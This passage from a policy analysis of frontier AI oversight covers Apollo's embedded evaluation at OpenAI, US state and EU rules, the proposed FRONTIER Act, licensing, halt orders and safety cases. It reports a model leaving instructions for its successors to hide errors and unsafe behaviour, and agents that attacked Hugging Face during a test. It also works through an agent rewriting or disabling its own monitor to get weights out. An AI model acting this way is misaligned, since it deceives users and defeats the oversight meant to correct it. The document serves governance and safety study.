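Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most ambitious assessment. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and investigate subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors. There is some reason to look for this, because UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions during training that told future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

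Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If Apollo finds no subversion in the records of internal use, that is good evidence only if a model planning subversion would leave reasoning that someone could recognise. One confirmed attempt, however, would disprove the third claim.

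For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitoring flagged. Apollo can run its own tests on versions of a model saved during training. Access covers only agreed models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

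Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was switched off for two weeks. Before publishing this, Apollo must confirm it with other evidence or obtain a formal attestation, in which OpenAI vouches for the information. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't access the relevant records, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

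OpenAI has a legitimate reason for such a rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But the rule gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Employees usually talk to assessors because they know something the official records don't show, and in those cases Apollo is least likely to find independent proof.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a manager's misconduct would therefore have good reason not to approach them.

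By early December, Apollo was publicly dissatisfied. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may have something useful to say about the first claim but very little about the third, which concerns everything the models do inside the company. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, doubted that Apollo could reach any definitive result.

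### A real advance or a broken pledge?

The agreements improve on the 2025 contracts. OpenAI used to keep even the terms confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now describe their terms and disclose what OpenAI withheld. They can also study training and internal tests that earlier assessors rarely saw. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of these assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

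That is true of the law, but OpenAI was under considerable political pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the announcement alongside news that California had sued the company that week over its safety practices. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord.

Mowshowitz also argues that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's pledge, and two of the assessors support him. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo says its terms fall below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Mother Jones questions whether an assessment is independent if the company has the final say over much of its scope. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this criticism rests on terms the assessors published themselves.

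OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Anthropic agrees that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled. But the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer can come much closer to meeting them.

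OpenAI does well against those conditions by using several organisations with different expertise, and Transluce can go directly to the board committee, as the Forum asked. The limits on interviews and the ban on publishing results about internal models fall well short. The placements are also temporary, whereas Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment and accept periodic reviews only as an interim step.

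Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. These restrictions would have mattered before the Hugging Face attack, when staff noticed strange behaviour and discussed whether to stop the test. An assessor who could see one training run and speak only to approved researchers might easily have missed this. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not agreed on the details.

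## What do laws and formal agreements now require?

No law required the companies to admit these assessors, and the companies negotiated the terms of the work. The companies' legal duties come mainly from three US state laws and the European Union's AI Act. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The table shows where each of these stood in December 2026.

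| Measure | Who is covered | What they must do themselves | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report risks and incidents | State officials receive reports; no required audit | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same, plus filing a disclosure statement | An office in the Department of Financial Services; no required audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
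| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Much the same companies | Much the same, plus filing a disclosure statement | An independent auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the weights | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
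| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Write a framework and report on each model | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | None of its own | Published July 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developers, in three sizes | Publish reports; larger companies also follow a framework | An annual auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not enacted |
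| White House Accord | Six signatories | Run internal controls and checks | An outside auditor and a board committee | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million. Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation, which equals the cost of one day of idle computers in the earlier example of a paused training run. The FRONTIER Act's fine would also start at $1 million, but it would reach $30 million for a violation that lasted 30 days.

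### Three state laws on one model

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer writes its own safety framework, but the state can fine it for violating that framework. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and it may not punish staff who report serious dangers.

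The law requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely but kept some additions, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and share the cost of the office that supervises them. The Department of Financial Services can also write rules requiring further reporting. The bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

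Illinois's law requires the audits that the two earlier states left out. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for audits in both of those states without success. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person harmed by a violation can't sue under it.

Illinois and New York require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to a briefing on Mondaq. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In Illinois, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

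The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test and injured nobody. A similar attack would probably not be reportable under the Illinois definition unless it caused more than $1 billion in damage. California's law has the same injury condition for loss of control.

### What the Illinois auditor does

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the size test, whichever is later. The bill text that the Illinois Senate passed sets out the procedure in detail.

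The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the part of the act on safety frameworks, which requires it to publish a framework, follow it, keep it up to date and report on new models. If the company promises in its framework that engineers will log everything a research agent does, the auditor must check whether they did. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff responsible for them enough power.

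The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough. A company that promises to test its research agent once a year could pass the audit by doing so, even if a cautious expert would test the agent every week. The auditor can recommend better ways of complying, but the company doesn't have to accept the advice under the act.

Auditors must show that they are competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and no state agency has to approve the choice. The text does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns far more from consulting for a developer than from auditing it would be disqualified.

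The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, it can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare 40 permissions with 31 approvals. The access rule doesn't expressly cover interviews or live systems, and a company and its auditor could easily disagree about what is "reasonably necessary".

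The audit report describes any material departures from the rules and the company's reasons for them. It names the people who did the audit, explains their methods and discloses their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

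Under the Senate's text, state officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. A later investigation might therefore recover the redacted passages, but officials reading the report when it comes out can't easily tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a serious failure.

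The attorney general can fine a company for skipping the audit or for failing to follow its framework. A bad report doesn't automatically stop any work. It would mainly give the attorney general evidence and embarrass the company publicly. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the law part of a shift from disclosure to verification. That description is fair, because states have so far mostly relied on what developers tell them.

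### California regulates the auditors

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois by regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Its governor signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026.

AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. A second briefing on Mondaq describes the conditions. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or take a job in which an outside interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. In each report, they must state the audit's limits and whether the company followed its own safety standards, and they must keep their records for at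 least ten years.

SB 813 adds a voluntary qualification for auditors. Those that show the state they have expertise in assessing AI risks can become independent verification organisations, which must report every year on their methods, their funding and any changes in how they are run.

If a developer hires one of these organisations and is later sued over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The briefing calls this phrase unclear but suggests that courts might count an audit in the company's favour. A careful company may find that worth paying for, but audits are optional, so a careless company can go without one.

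California's AB 1405 controls the quality of auditors, and the Illinois act creates demand for them. The two laws may not support each other, though, because AB 1405 focuses on compliance with California's own laws. An auditor who checks only compliance with the Illinois act may not need to register in California.

On 18 September the governor signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The order also convened a group of national experts, and it told the state's Government Operations Agency to send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four proposals:

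- placing verification organisations inside frontier developers
- having them verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify
- reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model

The last proposal would address the gap that the Hugging Face attack revealed. The order called for advice on whether these measures were feasible and effective, but did not impose any of them on developers.

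### Europe's rules and the Code of Practice

The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk four extra duties. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and the equipment they run on. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

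The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. One of its recitals, which explain how to read the law, also excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that develops a model only to speed up its own research could argue that the Act doesn't apply. That argument becomes much weaker once the company plans to release the model, because under the Act, providers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life.

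The Code of Practice gives companies a detailed way to meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and a company can try to comply in another way. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign this chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and give the AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

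This last promise could require a company to stop research, which no US state law expressly does. But the company makes the judgement itself and doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The Code gives companies more discretion over outside checks of their procedures than over these model tests.

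The Commission has stronger powers than the states. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But a provider doesn't need a licence before it begins training.

### The FRONTIER Act's three sizes of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a national oversight system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. A new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would write the detailed rules. Developers would be grouped by size, and each group would have all the duties of the groups below it.

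| Developer | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large (over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development) | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
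| Very large (over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent) | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continually whether its safeguards are adequate |

The bill's annual audit closely follows the one in Illinois, and some of the wording is identical. The bill gives the auditor more access by adding staff, records and systems to what the company must make available. It also counts a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

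The licensed verifier has a broader job than the auditor, who would check whether a very large developer followed its framework. The verifier would assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't soften a draft before officials saw it.

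After receiving a report, the company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the plan. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. Under the bill, later regulations would set out when a company must carry out a correction.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could allow a great deal of danger. If a verifier estimated a model's benefits at $50 billion and its chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster at 4%, the expected harm would be $40 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass. The verifier would also need a reliable estimate of the benefits, and much of the evidence would come from the developer.

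The bill would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence. They could lose it if models they had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. But the developer would still choose its verifier. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Small organisations might refuse the work without that protection, but the protection would also remove one of the usual penalties for a careless report.

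### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover development and internal use as well as release, and it would apply to developers of every size. A verifier who found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an emergency. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

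The power is useful only if someone notices the danger in time. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an official in Washington could hardly have acted sooner. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give companies more certainty, but it would leave the government without a fallback if the Secretary were reluctant to act.

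A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power to order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event its sponsors were responding to.

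### Would federal law replace the state laws?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. In July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies.

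The bill would give companies a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange their first audit, but its ban on state rules would take effect immediately. If courts applied the ban to existing laws, California's requirements could lapse months before the federal ones began.

Trahan has since proposed a different approach that would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a summary of the new proposal on 19 November. She had not released the full text by 29 November. Under such a federal minimum, Illinois could keep its audit, and another state could require more. Illinois's act already lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state finds that the standard includes audits and incident reports at least as strict as its own.

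Technology companies want a single national standard because complying with different state laws is expensive. The three existing laws are so similar that this cost is probably modest today, but it would rise if states required different kinds of audit. A weak national standard would prevent states from trying stronger rules, and so far Illinois is the only state that has enacted a compulsory audit of frontier developers.

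The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Bills that haven't passed will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits and would reject any bill that stopped states from going further.

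### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September. As the National Law Review explains, it describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
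3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls and the company's ability to detect problems.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure the company acts on them.

This resembles the three lines of defence that banks use, with an outside auditor added. It also covers training, so it is broader in that respect than laws that apply mainly at release. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that has no legal effect. The document creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies.

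The accord also doesn't specify who counts as independent, what auditors must test or whether anyone has to publish the results. Two companies could both claim to comply even if one gave a team of specialists six months with its internal systems and the other paid a consultant to read its policies for a week.

State law could give some of these promises legal consequences. In Illinois, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that announced an outside audit that never took place could therefore be fined for the announcement, although the accord sets no penalty for skipping the audit. The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify" the steps later.

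### Audits as the upper limit

A tiered scheme uses audits for moderate-risk work, and American rules mostly require nothing stricter. In Illinois, the strictest routine check on a developer's conduct is the annual audit, and the accord's nearest equivalent is an outside check. California and New York don't require either kind of check.

The FRONTIER Act would go somewhat further, because a verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate. But the company could start work before the verifier reviewed it, and the government would have to intervene to stop the work. Illinois forbids large companies to develop a frontier model until they have filed a disclosure statement, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is more like registering a business than getting a licence for an experiment.

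These measures also classify companies by size and leave developers to classify the projects. The high-risk agent in the first example could rewrite the software monitoring it. In Illinois, a registered company could start using that agent whenever it chose, provided its own framework allowed this. If it started just after an audit, almost a year might pass before the next one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier should look sooner, but six months is still a long time for an agent that can change its own monitoring.

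### China's review of research before it starts

China requires advance approval for some research. Its *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, in force since December 2023, apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the organisation.

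The committee can approve most projects itself. Two or more of its members can use a simplified procedure for work with minimal risk or a minor change to an approved plan. Other projects go to the whole committee, which can approve a plan, ask for changes or reject it. The committee also checks on the work later.

Projects on a national list need a second review by outside experts, which a government body arranges. The committee first approves the project, then the institution applies for the experts' opinion, and researchers can begin only if both reviews are favourable. Three entries on the 2023 list concern AI or systems that use it:

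- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

An AI-specific version of the measures followed in 2026. The industry ministry and other agencies had published a draft in August 2025, which kept these three entries as the list for outside review. The draft also let organisations without a suitable committee send projects to a specialist ethics centre.

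This is close to the tiered scheme in form, with an internal committee for ordinary projects and outside approval for a short list of others, but the projects on the list are quite different. The list includes AI that can influence public opinion, which reflects the Chinese government's concern with political control as well as safety. It doesn't include training runs based on size alone, or experiments that make a model better at breaking into computer networks. An agent that trains its own successor might count as a highly autonomous system, but only if the reviewers decided that a company's research servers were a setting with safety risks.

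## What would a stricter regime for high-risk work require?

Under a stricter regime, someone outside the company would decide whether a high-risk project could go ahead. Governments have five main instruments for this, which the table lists from mildest to most severe.

| Instrument | Who decides | On what evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory security and containment | A regulator sets the precautions; the developer decides when to start | Inspections, and attempts to get past the precautions | The regulator can penalise the developer, but the work may already have begun |
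| Accepted safety case | An outside reviewer | The developer's argument that the project is safe enough, and the tests behind it | The project waits |
| Licence | A licensing authority | The developer's security, plans and record, often with a safety case | The authority refuses or sets conditions |
| Order to halt | A senior official, usually with review by a court | Signs of severe harm | The work continues |
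| Prohibition | A legislature, or governments by treaty | Whether the project fits the description of banned work | Nothing changes, because no proof of safety would earn permission |

An order to halt a project hurts a company more than a refused licence, because it interrupts work the company has already spent money on. But when nobody knows how dangerous a project is, a halt order protects the public less than a licence requirement, because officials have to find the evidence themselves.

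### Security and containment

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) set out the precautions they would expect when AI agents do much of the work of building AI. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at American, Canadian and Chinese institutions. It defines two thresholds and makes two recommendations for each.

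A developer reaches the first threshold when agents do most of its internal research and engineering, meaning that giving them up would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, the developer should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems. It should also have tools that would catch an agent misusing a lot of computing power, for example by starting a training run that nobody authorised. Unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy, these precautions have to work even if the agents try to defeat them.

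At the second threshold, agents could produce AI capable of disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people. They could do so within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By the time agents reach this threshold, the developer should be promptly telling its government about any potentially catastrophic risk, including risks from models it uses only internally. It should also be able to stop well-funded attackers, insiders and its own AI systems from stealing its software.

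Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They would make poor legal triggers because no company will lay off half its engineers to test whether it has reached the first, and demonstrating the second could cause the disaster it describes. A regulator could instead use the warning signs they list, such as how much code agents write and how long a task agents can complete. The rules would have to apply early, because Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

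### A safety case before the work starts

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Take the agent that would run the training of its company's next flagship model and could rewrite its own monitoring software. The company might argue that the agent couldn't copy the model's weights to an outside machine, because the monitor would stop it and the network would block anything the monitor missed. Suppose that in tests, the monitor misses 5% of attempts and the network fails to block 2%. If the two failures are unrelated, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed (0.05 × 0.02).

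A good reviewer would notice that an agent able to rewrite the monitor can also switch it off. Only the network would then be left to stop it, so one attempt in 50 would succeed, 20 times as many as the company claimed. Both test results were accurate, but they didn't support the company's conclusion. The company could apply again after removing the agent's access to the monitor.

OpenAI accepted part of this idea in September 2026, when it said that safety cases should precede further frontier reinforcement learning runs. A case written before a run can expose a containment gap in time to close it. But a high-risk tier also needs an outside reviewer who can reject the case.

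In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a higher standard. He wants extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops or deploys the most capable systems, with lighter rules for weaker or more specialised ones. Nobody can yet guarantee how a frontier model will behave, so a regulator who took "guarantees" literally would approve none of these systems. To approve any, the regulator would have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

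Aguirre would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train or run a model. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. More limited systems could qualify for protection from this liability, which would give developers a financial reason to build less dangerous systems that fall into a lower tier.

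### Licences

An authority could license a company, a single project or both. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the example of nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. An AI developer could similarly need separate permits to train a model, use it internally and release it.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes three licences in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*:

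- A training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to explain how they would manage the risks and shut the system down.
- A compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and identify their customers.
- An application licence for anyone who builds on a licensed model. Applicants would declare what the model was for, and the regulator would automatically approve uses that closely resembled existing ones and added no significant abilities.

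A data centre at the 10^17 limit would need to run continuously for more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites too small for a large training run, which makes it harder to hide a run by splitting it between them. The application licence is also meant to cover changes to approved models, so it would probably cover the hypothetical project to improve an existing model's hacking skills, which neither compute test covered.

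The regulator would be an independent agency led by commissioners from both parties serving staggered terms. An expert board would set the licensing thresholds and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model. ControlAI suggests funding the agency through fees on regulated companies. The proposal sets no deadline for decisions and describes no appeals process, though applicants would need both.

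### Orders to halt

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes stricter limits on emergency powers. Named senior officials could order a company to stop developing, using or releasing a model. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent, and the company could appeal.

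Seventy-two hours is much shorter than the 45 days a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act. The shorter period protects companies from arbitrary orders, but after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, officials might have to go to court before anyone understood the problem.

In addition to emergency orders, ARI would require each company to include conditions for stopping in its safety framework. If officials and the company disagreed about whether a precaution was adequate, the work would stop until they resolved the dispute, which would put most of the burden of proof on the company.

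The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, suggests redirecting companies' resources away from high-risk research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found this request vague and tried to make it concrete in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* Under their proposal, the government would identify the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for it. Companies that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Because the computers would keep running, this kind of pause would cost much less than one that left them idle.

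The think tank's 23 recommendations mostly prepare for such a decision. They include transparency laws, research on verifying how companies use their chips, and at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None would require a licence. This is a sensible start if the danger is still some years off, but if it came sooner, the government would have no power to refuse one.

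### Prohibition

ControlAI would ban some AI systems regardless of how much computing power went into them, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or escape their designated environments. It also wants a rule that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". Taken literally, this would outlaw much of the leading developers' current work, since AI already writes most of their new code. Another ban, as printed, allows development only if a robust safety case *cannot* be made, which is presumably a drafting error.

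The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, has drafted a more detailed ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in American state laws. It is also below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could continue to use existing models.

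The United States and China would lead the agreement. They and their partners would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how people used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Otherwise, better algorithms would gradually make a limit on training runs less effective. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would mean giving up useful technology, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that governments currently lack the political will to adopt it.

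### How a project would enter and leave the high-risk tier

A project could move into the stricter tier because of a forecast made before training, a test result, an accident or a change in what an AI agent is allowed to do. A company that needed permission only after proving its model was dangerous would benefit from testing slowly. Requiring permission whenever the company can't rule out the danger would instead give it a reason to test quickly and well.

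A rule triggered by faster AI progress could apply under one set of benchmarks but not another. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest its Mythos models put AI progress on a faster trend, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. ARI proposes that companies report on the automation of their research every quarter and disclose any material change within four business days, so that officials would not have to rely on public benchmarks alone.

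Once something triggers the stricter tier, an interim hold would stop the dangerous activity while the company prepared its case. Security work and carefully contained tests should continue, because the company needs them to show whether the project is safe. For example, if an agent can rewrite its monitor, the company could immediately withdraw that permission and keep testing the agent on a copy of the system.

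The reviewer would then approve the project, refuse it or approve it with conditions. This decision should have a deadline, and the law has to specify what happens if the reviewer misses it. Automatic approval would let a dangerous project start because an office was short of staff, while officials could use automatic refusal to block a project by ignoring it. If a project could cause irreversible harm, it would be safer to continue the hold and let the company ask a court to order a decision.

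The hold should also continue during an appeal against a refusal, or applicants could start work just by filing an appeal. Approvals need a check too, since FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request. The reviewing body could publish its reasons and let its technical staff record any dissent.

A project could leave the tier when new evidence showed that it was less dangerous than feared, or when better safeguards had reduced the risk. The reviewer, not the developer, should make that decision. ARI suggests that progress in AI safety could justify relaxing technical requirements, but never accepting a smaller margin of safety.

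### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is an example of a model whose developer, OpenAI, controlled the process for changing its risk category. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It designated the model Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and judged whether Astra met it. It also decided when to restart its largest planned training run, and did so four days before the designation. It chose Astra's safeguards and decided they were good enough for release. Outsiders tested Astra, but none of them could refuse permission, and no American law required OpenAI to get anyone's consent.

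If suspicion had been enough to trigger a permission rule, Astra would have entered the high-risk tier on 7 August. OpenAI would then have needed separate decisions on whether it could train the model further, use it internally and release it. A regulator that waited for OpenAI's designation would have acted 25 days later, and people inside the company could already use the model during that time.

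A reviewer might have approved all three, perhaps as quickly as OpenAI did. A model that finds security flaws can help people repair them, so delay would have had a downside. But OpenAI would have had to persuade someone with no financial interest in the release.

### Has the US government held up releases?

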